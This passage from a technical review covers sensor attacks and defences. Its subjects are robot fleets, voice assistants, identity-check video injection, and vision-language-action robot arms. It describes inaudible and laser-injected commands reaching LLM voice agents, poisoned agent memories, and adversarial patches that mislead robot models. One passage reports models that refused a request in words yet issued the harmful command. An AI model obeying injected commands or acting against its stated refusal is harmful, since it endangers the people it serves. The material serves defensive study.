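| Robots, random false reports | 85.3% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Objects, random false reports | 83.3% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Robots, cautious false reports | 85.1% | 83.8% | 86.5% |
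| Objects, cautious false reports | 88.3% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Robots, 40–50% compromised | 62.1% | 58.9% | 89.1% |
| Objects, 40–50% compromised | 80.6% | 81.5% | 93.3% |

In the cautious case, compromised robots made only false reports that their neighbours' reports seemed to support. None of the methods was much better at finding these robots than trusting every robot, but they still rejected many of the false objects. For a robot planning its path, rejecting false objects may matter more than knowing which robots reported them. MATE's figure in the 40–50% test is low partly because the scoring counts a run as zero if the method ends up trusting no robot.

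Wang and colleagues also tested NeST-Bayes, without retraining, in a more realistic simulation of a warehouse where shelves blocked much of the view. Two of the five robots were compromised. NeST-Bayes trusted 92% of the good robots, and 92.5% of the robots it trusted were good. But it accepted only 85% of the real objects, so a robot that treated every rejected object as empty space could still hit something.

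A group of five robots with two compromised satisfies N > 2M, but the condition also has to hold among the robots that can see each object. If only three robots can see a box and two of them are compromised, good robots elsewhere in the warehouse can't correct the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest sending robots to look again at doubtful objects, which would add viewpoints.

### Robots that report false positions

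Wang and colleagues assume that every robot reports its own position truthfully. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a fleet of robot taxis. A central planner sends taxis to passengers based on the positions the taxis report. A compromised taxi can falsely report that it is close to a passenger, receive the job and never turn up.

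The planner keeps two kinds of evidence on each taxi. It compares the reported position with an independent reference and converts the gap into a trust score, using a scale based on real GPS spoofing data. It also records pickups. A completed pickup counts in the taxi's favour, while an expired request counts against the last taxi assigned to it and any other taxi that should already have reached the passenger. The pickup record helps because a small false displacement may hardly change the trust score, but the missed pickups still accumulate.

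The planner classes a taxi as adversarial if either kind of evidence is strong enough, and as cooperative only if both kinds support it. All other taxis are suspects, which keep working while the evidence builds up. The planner permanently removes adversarial taxis from the fleet, which also improves its forecasts. It chooses between assignments by simulating what will happen next, and in the simulation every taxi does its job. Francos and colleagues found that undetected adversaries can make this planning perform worse than a simpler method that doesn't look ahead. In experiments with real demand data from San Francisco taxis, removing the adversaries restored the advantage of looking ahead and kept the backlog of requests under control.

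The experiments gave the planner an unrealistic advantage because the independent reference was the taxi's true position. A real fleet would need another reference, such as roadside cameras or inertial sensors.

The model also assumes that any taxi reporting a false position is malicious. A good taxi driving through a spoofed area would also report a false position, and removing it permanently would be wrong if its receiver recovered a few streets later. Spoofing across a whole district could make the planner remove every taxi there, even though a single transmitter caused all the false positions. Grouping the taxis by location before deciding which to remove would help the planner detect the common cause, much as Raymaker and colleagues looked for ships whose positions went wrong at the same time.

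## Inputs injected into microphones and cameras

When a compromised robot reports a box that isn't there, other robots nearby can contradict it. A phone that checks a customer's identity has one front camera and usually nothing to compare its images with. Injected input may also seem normal. A voice assistant may receive the words "unlock the door" in clear speech although nobody spoke, and a bank may receive a sharp video of a customer's face that the phone's camera never recorded.

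### Speech that nobody spoke

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and speech-recognition software treats a speech-like voltage as a voice. *DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that sounds too high for people to hear can also produce such a voltage, because microphone hardware distorts some of them into a signal that resembles speech. Phones and smart-home devices accepted these signals as commands. Song and Mittal (2017), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, reported high success rates against an Android phone and an Amazon Echo speaker. In *Light Commands* (2020), smart speakers, phones and tablets responded to light as if it were sound.

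As with a spoofed satellite receiver, the device's observation model leaves out a possible cause of its readings, in this case an injected signal. A better speech recogniser would not fix this, because it would only transcribe the false command more accurately.

Newer assistants run on large language models, and *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that inaudible audio reached both commercial and open models. A false command can also do more harm than it could in 2017. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) surveys voice agents that remember earlier conversations, use other software and control cars, homes or robots. A false statement stored in such an agent's memory can influence what the agent does weeks later.

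### Blocking the signal or recognising it

One defence stops the signal before it reaches the microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, describe a small 3D-printed cover with no electronics. Its internal channels filter out inaudible sound, and its opaque resin blocks light. They tested it on nine devices against three inaudible attacks and five that hide commands in ordinary-sounding audio, and it stopped every tested case within the attacks' normal range. It also worked against a laser attack.

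The cover's own designers ran these controlled tests. But a cover that removes unwanted causes of the microphone's signal makes the observation model correct again, so the device doesn't have to estimate whether someone is spoofing its microphone. However, any usable cover has to let speech through, so it can't block an audible recording of the owner.

Other defences look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recording. Sound in a room echoes off the walls, but a light beam aimed at a microphone does not. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* (2023) proposes a detector based on this difference. Detectors for inaudible sound compare a recording with the normal pattern of speech or search for remnants of the original signal.

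Such detectors are hard to transfer between devices. According to Ning and colleagues, microphones differ in sensitivity and frequency response, so a detector that works on one model may fail on another. The smart speakers they checked from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei also restrict access to raw audio, which keeps outside researchers from installing or testing a detector on them.

Many smart speakers have several microphones, but comparing the words each one picks up would not help against inaudible sound, because they share the same kind of hardware and can all convert the signal into the same false words. Comparing the signal's strength at each microphone is a better test, because high-pitched sound weakens differently from speech as it passes around the device. Wang and colleagues describe a defence called EarArray that uses this difference. *Light Commands* also suggests comparing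 microphones, because a narrow beam of light may reach only one of them while a voice reaches them all.

The language model itself often has little ability to notice any of this. In many voice agents, a speech recogniser first turns the sound into text, which removes every trace of how the sound was produced. Some newer models process audio directly and could in principle learn to recognise those traces. But Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* that models that compress audio into a limited set of units may discard cues that matter for safety, while models that keep the continuous signal give attackers more to manipulate. They describe attack research as mature and defences as underdeveloped.

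### Confirming a command before acting on it

Even real speech may not be a command the agent should obey, because it could come from a television, a visitor or a conversation between two other people. Wang and colleagues divide the decision into two steps. The agent first infers who spoke and whether they were addressing it, then checks a policy to see whether that person may order that action. The system fails if the policy allows an action for the inferred speaker that it would forbid for the true one. An injected command causes this failure when the agent attributes it to the owner.

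Current defences mostly deal with one step at a time. Some separate the intended speaker from bystanders, some check that a voice is live, and others restrict what an agent may do. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that the restrictions on actions rarely use information about who spoke. Researchers have tested most of these restrictions on agents that receive text. Aegis, an evaluation covered in the survey, does test voice agents that use tools, and they sometimes exceeded their permissions. But few tests follow an injected sound through to a harmful action, so nobody knows how well the defences work together.

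A simple safeguard is to ask for confirmation before any action with serious consequences. Suppose asking counts as 1 unit of harm, unlocking a door on a false command counts as 10,000, and confirmation always exposes a false command. Asking is then worthwhile if more than one unlock command in 10,000 is false. Asking is never worthwhile for a lamp if a mistake is no worse than the nuisance of the question. The system needs only a rough idea of how often commands are false and doesn't have to detect which ones are.

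The confirmation has to use a different channel from the command. If the assistant asks "Are you sure?" and listens for a spoken "yes", whoever injected the command may be able to inject the answer. A tap on the owner's phone avoids this. The survey *Short-Range Audio Channels Security* (2020) notes that older voice assistants started only when the user pressed a button, and that returning to this design would greatly reduce the problem. But it would also end hands-free use, which drivers and many disabled people depend on. Requiring the button only for door locks, payments and similar actions would preserve most of the convenience.

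The check should also be outside the language model. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which models refused a harmful request in words but still issued the command to carry it out. A separate program controlling the lock would have blocked the command whatever the model wrote. The same program could handle false memories if each memory were labelled with its source. One system in the survey stores these labels separately, so that they are not lost when the agent summarises its memories, and blocks risky actions that depend on memories from untrusted sources.

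### Video that never came from the camera

Companies that let people open accounts online often ask them to film their face and an identity document. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to cheat this check. In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, a mask or a screen in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, software replaces the camera's video before the identity-checking software receives it. The replacement may be a recording, or live video of a person whose face a program swaps for the victim's.

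Better defences against presentation attacks have encouraged injection. Kévin Carta, who directs a testing laboratory, says in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best systems can easily recognise a screen in front of the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. No single make of phone is to blame. Biometric Update's *Not an iPhone issue* argues that injection is possible wherever someone has compromised the path between the camera and the app. In August 2026, Okunytė (2026), in *This Android toolkit feeds fake selfies to KYC systems*, reported the discovery of a toolkit that passes off fake images as a live camera feed. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks have to carry out.)

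There is little good evidence of how common injection is. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that the security company Entrust detected 165% more deepfakes than in the previous year. Deepfakes are realistic videos, images or recordings made or altered by AI. The increase could reflect more attacks, more customers or a better detector, and Entrust sells identity checks. The figure also isn't limited to injected deepfakes, and it leaves out injected videos that are genuine recordings. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues collected 2,812 attack sessions and 30,000 genuine ones, but the ratio in their data set is not a reliable measure of how often attacks occur. More independent results may come from the US Department of Homeland Security, which is extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents, according to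 Kimery's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026).

### What doubt can add when nothing looks wrong

Suppose one identity check in 1,000 uses an injected video. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a false source after the software has examined the video:

odds after = odds before × P(video | false source) / P(video | real camera)

If the forgery is perfect, the video is equally likely from either source, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change however long the software examines the picture. A sensor-health variable would still be useful, because it would represent the one-in-1,000 chance of fraud that remains after a flawless video, and the system could require more evidence before opening an account. But the variable can't detect the forgery without evidence that makes the fraction differ from 1.

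This evidence can come from traces in the signal, a challenge the false source can't answer, or authentication of the channel. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations*, part of the US standards agency's 2025 identity guidelines, recommends all of these against video injection. The table compares how they perform against three kinds of fraud.

| Evidence | Injected recording of the real person | Injected live face swap | Screen held up to a real camera |
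|---|---|---|---|
| Traces in the picture | Few or none | Sometimes | Often |
| Challenge to the person | Exposes most recordings | May not help | Depends on what the screen shows |
| Challenge to the camera | Often exposes it | Often exposes it | No help |
| Signature from the camera | Exposes it | Exposes it | No help |

*Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes one such trace: in a face-swap video, the face's appearance can vary too much or too little for a real face. A stolen recording of the real customer lacks this trace because the face in it is real. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues add that better face-swapping has made image-based detection methods less effective.

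### Challenges to the person and to the camera

A challenge asks for something that a recording is unlikely to contain. Suppose an app tells the user three times to turn their head in one of four directions, chosen at random each time. A recording has a one-in-64 chance of matching by luck. If genuine users get all three turns right 95% of the time, a pass is about 61 times as likely from a genuine user as from a recording. A pass is almost no evidence against a live face swap, because a real person is in front of a camera and can turn their head when asked.

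Kurmankhojayev and colleagues instead test the camera with a web application that requests changes to settings such as the picture size during an identity check. The application compares each request with the setting that the browser reports and with the video it receives, and measures how long the change took. A physical camera has to reconfigure its hardware, so its responses tend to differ from those of software that imitates a camera. Cameras, browsers and phones vary too much for any single response to be decisive, so the researchers trained a model to classify the whole pattern of responses without analyzing the face.

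The model ranked a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session more than 90% of the time. But a working system has to set a threshold for rejecting sessions. At a threshold that let through 10% of attacks, the model rejected 14.6% of genuine users. At one that let through only 1%, it rejected 68.3% of genuine users.

At the first threshold, attacks raise an alarm about six times as often as genuine sessions (90% against 14.6%). If one session in 1,000 is an attack, an alarm raises the probability of an attack only to about 0.6%. At the stricter threshold, the rates are 99% and 68.3%, so an alarm is only weak evidence of an attack. A pass is much stronger evidence that a session is genuine, because genuine users pass about 32 times as often as attackers. A bank could therefore use the strict threshold to let some customers skip further checks, but it shouldn't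 turn away everyone else.

The researchers also report that, at a threshold that lets through 0.1% of attacks, the model rejected 91.7% of genuine users. This result is very uncertain because they tested the model on a fifth of their data, which included about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of 560 is less than one attack. Attacks and genuine sessions also came from different mixtures of devices. On Linux computers, for example, there were 225 attacks and only nine genuine sessions. The model may therefore have partly learned to recognise types of device that were common among the attacks. However, the researchers say that a larger data set noticeably improved the model's performance, and they intend it as one layer among several.

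### What a signed frame proves

A camera could also sign its video, much as Galileo signs its messages. A chip inside the camera would hold a secret key, and the bank's server would reject any frame that software had replaced on the way. An old frame would still have a valid signature, so the server should also send a new random number for the camera to include in the signed data.

The signature has to come from the camera's own hardware. If an app adds it later, someone who controls the phone can have a false frame signed. Device attestation partly protects against this by using a secure chip to prove to the server that the phone is running approved software.

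Few cameras offer this kind of protection today, and many webcams and built-in cameras are unprotected. Experts cited in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say cryptographic proof from a camera's built-in software is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon.

A missing signature is weak evidence of forgery when few genuine customers have cameras that sign their frames. Suppose 20% of genuine customers have one, and no forged video has a valid signature. Every forgery is then unsigned, but so are 80% of genuine videos, so a missing signature raises the odds of forgery by only a quarter. If 99% of genuine customers had such a camera, a missing signature would multiply the odds by 100. Signed video therefore becomes much more useful as more customers have it, which may discourage the first companies from paying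 for it.

A valid signature proves that a particular camera recorded a particular pattern of light, but not that a customer was in front of the camera. If someone holds up a screen showing the customer's face, the camera records the screen and produces a validly signed recording. Faults can also go undetected this way, because a camera with mud on its lens will still sign its images.

Signatures and liveness checks therefore complement each other. A liveness check looks for signs of a real person, such as blinking, natural movement or the depth of a face, which a flat screen lacks. If signatures made injection impractical, attackers would have to go back to putting fakes in front of the camera, where Carta considers detection strong. But he is judging current attacks, and attackers would have a new reason to improve their screens and masks.

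### Standards for testing injection detection

The European specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out how laboratories should test defences against injected biometric data. CEN, the European standards body, published the specification, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), in November 2024 with an initial validity of three years. After two years, CEN asks its members whether to turn it into a full European Standard. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), took effect in February 2026. It requires tests with genuine users as well as attacks. Without genuine users, a system could pass by rejecting almost everyone.

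The specification doesn't include tests for presentation attacks, which another standard covers, or evaluations of cryptographic hardware such as secure chips. A product that passes may still accept a screen held up to the camera, or have a signing key that someone can extract, so buyers need separate evidence on both.

ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* lists an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft, and Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. According to the European Association for Biometrics, the new standard will probably grade attacks by complexity. This would make results easier to interpret by distinguishing systems that stop only simple attacks from those that stop difficult ones. Meanwhile, the testing laboratory iBeta has started to offer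 tests against the European specification. A related project, ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, covers how to test and report deepfake detection. A separate European standard for identity checks, ETSI 119 461, already requires injection testing for services that follow it.

### Challenges a robot can set for itself

Identity checks rely on a server to test the phone, but a robot can test its own camera by moving. If it turns the camera slightly in a random direction, it can predict how the picture should shift and compare that prediction with what arrives. A frozen image won't shift at all, and an injected recording will shift in the wrong way. This movement is an information-gathering action like the ones in the POMDP model. It can expose faults that a signature would miss, since a camera can sign the same frozen frame repeatedly.

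The test fails if a forger can see the robot's movements and generate a matching view quickly enough. The test also takes time, and a robot holding something fragile may not be free to move. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 58 attacks on robots and similar systems and 61 defences, lists strict time limits among the main obstacles to checking inputs while a robot is working. It also lists provenance, meaning where each piece of a robot's information came from, as an open problem.

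Some robots have no obvious place for such a comparison. Liu and colleagues note that a vision-language-action model may not produce an explicit estimate of the world. Designers would then have to add a separate program that predicts the next picture, or train the model itself to make and check these predictions.

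## Robot arms with attacked, frozen or dark cameras

A robot arm that runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA) has other information to check a camera image against, even without an explicit estimate of its surroundings. Many such arms have a scene camera that overlooks the table, a wrist camera beside the gripper, and sensors that measure the positions of their joints. Recent experiments show how much the other sensors help when a camera fails or someone interferes with it.

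### From picture to movement

As Lu, Chen and colleagues explain in *Phantom Menace* (2025), a VLA has two main parts. The first is a vision-language model that developers have already trained on text and images from the internet. It divides each camera image into a grid of cells and converts each cell into a list of numbers. It does the same with the words of the instruction, which speech-recognition software has first turned into text if someone spoke it. The second part, the action decoder, converts the result into movements of the arm and gripper. In short,

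movements = f(images, instruction, joint measurements)

where f is the whole network. Some VLAs leave out the joint measurements, or proprioception.

This formula does not include sensor health. The network learns by imitating recordings of successful movements, normally made with working cameras, so it learns what to do when h = working. It has no output to signal that the camera has frozen, and it lacks the separate tracker and planner that can filter out a brief error in a self-driving car.

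Many VLAs also produce a series of movements at once and carry out several of them before using a new picture. This saves computing time, but the arm moves without visual feedback in between.

### Eight disturbances on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four VLAs: OpenVLA, an improved version called OpenVLA-OFT, and two versions of Physical Intelligence's π0. They disturbed the cameras in six ways, using light, sound or electromagnetic interference to wash out, blur or corrupt the picture. They disturbed the microphone in two ways, drowning out the instruction or adding a false one, with the kind of inaudible signal that also works on voice assistants.

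The researchers first applied the disturbances in LIBERO, a widely used simulator of tabletop tasks. OpenVLA normally succeeded 54 to 88% of the time, depending on the set of tasks, but medium blur reduced this to almost zero. π0 still succeeded 73 to 97% of the time with the same blur, perhaps because it combines images from several cameras.

They then tried all eight disturbances on a real arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

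| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Picture washed out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Projected pattern | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes from electromagnetic interference | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Picture wrongly pieced together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stripes from light | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction drowned out | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
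| False instruction added | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Some failures were more serious than an unfinished task. Grippers opened and dropped what they were holding, and arms hit objects, picked up the wrong ones or moved erratically.

The disturbances caused failures both in simulation and on the real arm, but the simulator greatly underestimated their effect on π0. Even the strongest simulated projection left π0 with at least 77% success, while the real one left it with one success in ten trials. Lu and colleagues nevertheless say the real trials agree closely with the simulation. The real arm's models had learned the task from only an hour of demonstrations, which may have made them more fragile. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

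A false instruction did the most damage to OpenVLA-OFT, which has an extra component to make it follow instructions more closely. As with the voice assistants, better understanding of language doesn't protect against false instructions.

### Training on disturbed pictures

Lu and colleagues defended against the six camera disturbances with adversarial training, mixing examples of them into the training data. In the simulator, this raised OpenVLA's success under medium blur from almost zero to between 46 and 67% on three sets of tasks, and to 8% on the longest tasks. Models that already performed well under medium disturbances had less room to improve.

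The researchers report that training lowered performance on clean pictures by about 3% on average, though π0 lost nearly eight percentage points on the longest tasks and almost nothing on some others. Training also didn't fix some problems. When the picture was pieced together wrongly, OpenVLA still succeeded less than 4% of the time on two of the four sets of tasks.

The test used the same six kinds of disturbance as the training, so it is weak evidence of how the models would handle a new one. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of errors in how a robot is set up, suggests that such training may not carry over. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on disturbed pictures succeeded 79% of the time instead of 59% when the camera was in the wrong position, but it did no better on errors that leave the picture unchanged, such as a mistake in the directions the arm uses for its movements.

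### Why a frozen picture is worse than a dark one

Cameras also fail without an attacker. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how two such faults affect π0.5, the successor to π0, and GR00T, a VLA from NVIDIA. One camera either sent only black images (a blackout) or kept sending the image from the moment the fault began (a freeze), while the other camera worked normally.

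π0.5 and GR00T nearly always succeeded with working cameras. With a dark scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 28.9% of the time and GR00T 51.6%. With a frozen scene camera, they succeeded 5.8 to 9.3% of the time. The same faults in the wrist camera reduced success more, to about 12 to 13% when it was dark and at most 3.6% when it was frozen.

The difference in physical behaviour was larger. With π0.5, the robot displaced an object it should have left alone in 5.3% of attempts when its wrist camera was dark from the start, and in 42.7% when the camera was frozen. It was touching something other than its target 1.4% of the time with a dark camera and 19.5% of the time with a frozen one. With GR00T, a robot joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3% of attempts with a dark wrist camera and 82% with a frozen one.

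A black picture is implausible if the lights are on, because a working camera would not produce it. A frozen picture creates an illusion in the sense defined earlier, because the camera took it while still working and nothing in the picture shows that it is old.

The error then grows through feedback. Suppose a simple controller moves a gripper towards a cup 10 centimetres away, covering a fifth of the visible distance at each step. The steps get smaller as the gripper approaches, provided the camera is working. If the image is frozen, the cup always appears 10 centimetres away, so the gripper moves 2 centimetres every time. It reaches the cup after five steps and is 10 centimetres past it after ten.

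Suh and colleagues measured a similar pattern in a VLA, which is more complicated. They compared the direction of each movement command with the command the model gave when the camera worked, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, when the robot would be easiest to stop, the typical score was at least 0.99, so the robot looked normal. Between about two and a half and four seconds, the score was typically close to 0.

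A black camera image can change the robot's movements at once, but it may also make them smaller. When π0.5's scene camera went dark, its average movement command shrank by about a quarter, compared with 7% when the camera froze. The smaller movements are safer, though the model has no explicit rule for producing them.

The one disadvantage of blackouts was that they caused more drops than freezes when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of attempts with a dark camera and 2% with a frozen one, and GR00T in 6.7% and 4%. These differences amount to only three or four extra drops in 150 attempts. When the scene camera failed, freezes caused more drops than blackouts.

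Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a dark scene camera, five with a frozen scene camera and none when the wrist camera was dark or frozen. In two of the nine successes with the dark scene camera, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, which the success rate doesn't count. When a camera froze, the arm consistently came closer to its joint limits in simulation, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

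### What the joints can and cannot replace

Proprioception, here joint measurements, helped most when a camera was dark. With a dark wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded 21.3% of the time with joint measurements and never without them. After the gripper had closed, leaving out joint measurements raised the share of dropped objects from 4% to 28.7% for π0.5 and from 6.7% to 42.7% for GR00T.

Joint measurements hardly improved success when the wrist camera was frozen. The version of π0.5 that used them touched and displaced slightly more objects than the version without them. The measurements showed that the arm had moved, but the model had not been trained to use this as a sign that the picture was out of date.

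To find out which information mattered, the researchers made parts of the scene invisible to one camera in the simulator. With most of the robot's arm hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 18.7% of the time without joint measurements and 63.3% with them. Joint measurements can show where the robot's hand is, but they don't locate objects. With the objects hidden from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time with or without joint measurements, although the scene camera still showed the objects.

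How much a VLA uses its joint measurements also depends on its training, and a second source of information is a backup only if the model has learned to use it. *LIBERO-RIG* found that adding noise to the reported joint positions did not affect success, apparently because the models located the arm by sight. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) found that a model can instead learn to rely on its joint measurements and learn too little from the camera.

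### When more success means more damage

One of the two remedies Suh and colleagues tried was to replace a camera's picture with a black one in a fifth of the training examples. This raised π0.5's success with a dark scene camera from about 22% to 94.7%. It also helped with frozen cameras, raising success from 2.7% to 53% for the scene camera and from zero to 30% for the wrist camera. But in the version without joint measurements, when the wrist camera froze, training on a dark wrist camera increased contact with other objects from 5.9% of the time to 10%, though the joints exceeded their speed limits less often.

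The other remedy needed no retraining. When a camera failed, the software replaced the network's internal representation of the picture with an average over normal training pictures. For π0.5 with a frozen camera, this reduced contact, displacement of objects and excessive speed. With a dark scene camera, it raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the robot also displaced another object in 13.3% of attempts, up from 6.7%. Suh and colleagues suggest that the black picture had restrained the robot, while the model may have treated the average as a valid picture and acted on it.

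Per 100 attempts, the replacement produced 42 more successes and between six and seven more attempts with a displaced object. It is therefore an improvement if displacing an object is less than about six times as bad as failing the task, which is probably true for wooden blocks but not for open bottles of acid.

### Telling the model that a camera is missing

*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, MINT, which gives the VLA an explicit variable marking each camera as available or missing. During training, the network ignores input from missing cameras and learns to act on the rest.

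If the scene cameras fail, MINT can also fill in their missing views with a second network, which predicts what they would show given the robot's recent actions. The network also predicts the wrist camera's picture, which the software can compare with the real one. The difference between the two pictures works like the innovation in a navigation filter. If the difference grows too large, or another check fails, the software stops using the predictions for the rest of the task and marks the scene cameras as missing again.

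In simulated kitchens, the researchers interrupted cameras partway through tasks that each model could complete with all its cameras. When they cut off the scene cameras early in pick-and-place tasks, an older version of GR00T completed 16.5% of the tasks without MINT and 62.2% with it. When they cut off the wrist camera instead, the figures were 16.3% and 42.3%. MINT helped π0.5 less, and it lowered that model's success rate after an early loss of the wrist camera from 5.9% to 2.7%. With no cameras, neither model could complete many pick-and-place tasks.

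Some of the gain came from extra training of any kind. But a version of GR00T that got the same amount of extra training with all cameras working completed 29% of tasks after losing the wrist camera early, compared with about 46% for MINT.

In these tests, the benchmark indicated to the model which camera had stopped. That is realistic when a cable comes loose and no pictures arrive. But a frozen camera still delivers pictures, so the robot would first have to detect that they are old.

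*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects a frozen camera by comparing its pictures with the robot's joint readings and recent commands. A still picture may only mean that the robot has paused, but if the joints have moved and the picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably old. The robot's normal movements are enough for this check, while a stationary robot would have to move its camera to perform it.

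Their system also chooses its response according to the problem. If the pictures are late, it tries to correct them, which raised π0's success rate from 76.2% to 86% in simulation. If they are frozen, it brings the arm to a controlled stop, which it did in time in every simulated trial with a frozen camera.

### Comparing the picture of the arm with its joints

Printed patterns placed in a camera's view can also mislead a VLA, and one pattern may work across many tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that these patterns disrupt how the network represents the robot itself. Some hide the real arm from the network, and it mistakes others for a second arm. The patterns can't change the joint readings, so the researchers used those as a reference.

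Their defence first calculates where the wrist and gripper should appear in the picture, using the joint positions, the shape of the robot and the known position of the camera. It marks the cells of the image that should contain them. It then examines the network's own representation of each cell and measures whether it is more typical of the robot or of the background, based on clean training pictures. The results become weights that add up to 1, with the highest weights on the cells that look most like the robot. The mismatch is

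D = √(Σ wₖ dₖ²)

where wₖ is the weight of cell k and dₖ is its distance from the nearest cell where the robot should be. If all the weight lies in the right place, D is zero. If a tenth of it lies ten cells away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 cells.

When D exceeds a threshold, the software finds the cells outside the expected robot area that contribute most to the mismatch. It hides them from the network one by one until D falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit. The VLA then acts on the rest of the picture.

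Wang and colleagues set the threshold without any examples of attacks. It caught 97.8% of attacked pictures for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean ones. At ten pictures a second, a 1.7% rate would mean about ten false alarms a minute, far too many if each one stopped the arm. But here a false alarm only hides a few cells, and success on clean pictures stayed within three percentage points of its usual level.

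In simulation, the attacks reduced OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less, and the defence raised it to between 40% and 75%. On a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. The defence detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the robot completed the task in 16.

The advantage of a second sensor was clearest when the researchers added a realistic second arm to the picture. On OpenVLA, four of the five detectors that examined only the picture did little better than chance, because the second arm looked natural. The detector that compared the picture with the arm's joint readings ranked an attacked picture as more suspicious than a clean one 97% of the time.

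The researchers also designed patterns with full knowledge of the defence. The patterns that avoided detection had little more effect on the robot than random noise. This is encouraging, but the researchers adapted only one kind of attack and tested it on one model and one set of tasks.

The same check can detect when something has knocked the camera, because the arm no longer appears where the old calibration predicts. The check ranked a picture from a camera turned by 3 degrees as more likely to be faulty than a normal one about 85% of the time, and at 5 degrees about 95%. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) found that turning the wrist camera by 10 degrees reduced π0.5's successes by about 40%, although it hardly affected another model.

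A high D could mean either a printed pattern or a displaced camera, and the right responses differ. Hiding part of the picture may counter a pattern, but a displaced camera needs recalibration. The method also assumes the joint sensors are correct. If one were wrong, its reading would conflict with the camera's and the software would hide parts of a good picture.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack would pass the check if it changed how the network represents a cup but not how it represents the robot. They expect such attacks to require more knowledge of the task and to transfer less easily.

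### Repairing the picture

A system can try to repair every picture before the VLA receives it, instead of looking for a mismatch. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) used pairs of clean and corrupted pictures to train a network to do this. When black lines covered half of the picture, π0.5's success rate in LIBERO fell from 90% to 2%, and repair brought it back to 87%. π0.5 already tolerated random noise well, and repairing noisy pictures reduced its success rate from 87% to 79%.

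Repair also changes good pictures slightly. This lowered π0.5's success rate by only one percentage point, but the smaller model SmolVLA fell from 58% to 47% on another set of simulated tasks. With heavy black lines, repair raised SmolVLA's success rate on those tasks from 20.6% to 32.2%. Repairing every picture would therefore help SmolVLA only if almost half of its pictures had lines like these, while for π0.5 a little over 1% would be enough.

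Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching on the repair only when the system detects corruption, which would require some estimate of sensor health. Such an estimate would also be useful because the repair network has to guess the missing parts of the picture, and the VLA receives those guesses as if the camera had recorded them. The guesses were good in these tests because the network had trained on the same tasks and kinds of corruption. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it might fill a gap with an empty table where there is a glass.

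A robot that detects a corrupted image also needs to know whether the corruption matters. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much a VLA's risk of failure would drop if a given corruption were removed. On a real arm running π0.5, near-darkness added 96 percentage points to the failure rate, fog 56, blur 24 and an unrelated object on the table 4. The model's estimates were within three points of these figures. A general-purpose vision-language model correctly ranked near-darkness as the most harmful but greatly overestimated the effect of the extra object, because it had no way of knowing what this robot could tolerate.

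Corruptions can also combine. For OpenVLA in simulation, poor lighting and a shifted viewpoint were each enough to cause failure. When both were present, fixing the lighting alone would have reduced the risk by an estimated four points, fixing the viewpoint alone by 19, and fixing both by 86. A robot that tried one repair at a time might wrongly conclude that neither was worth making. However, the method covers only kinds of corruption that appeared in its training, and the model for the real arm learned from only about 90 attempts.

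### Robust to lighting, blind to colour

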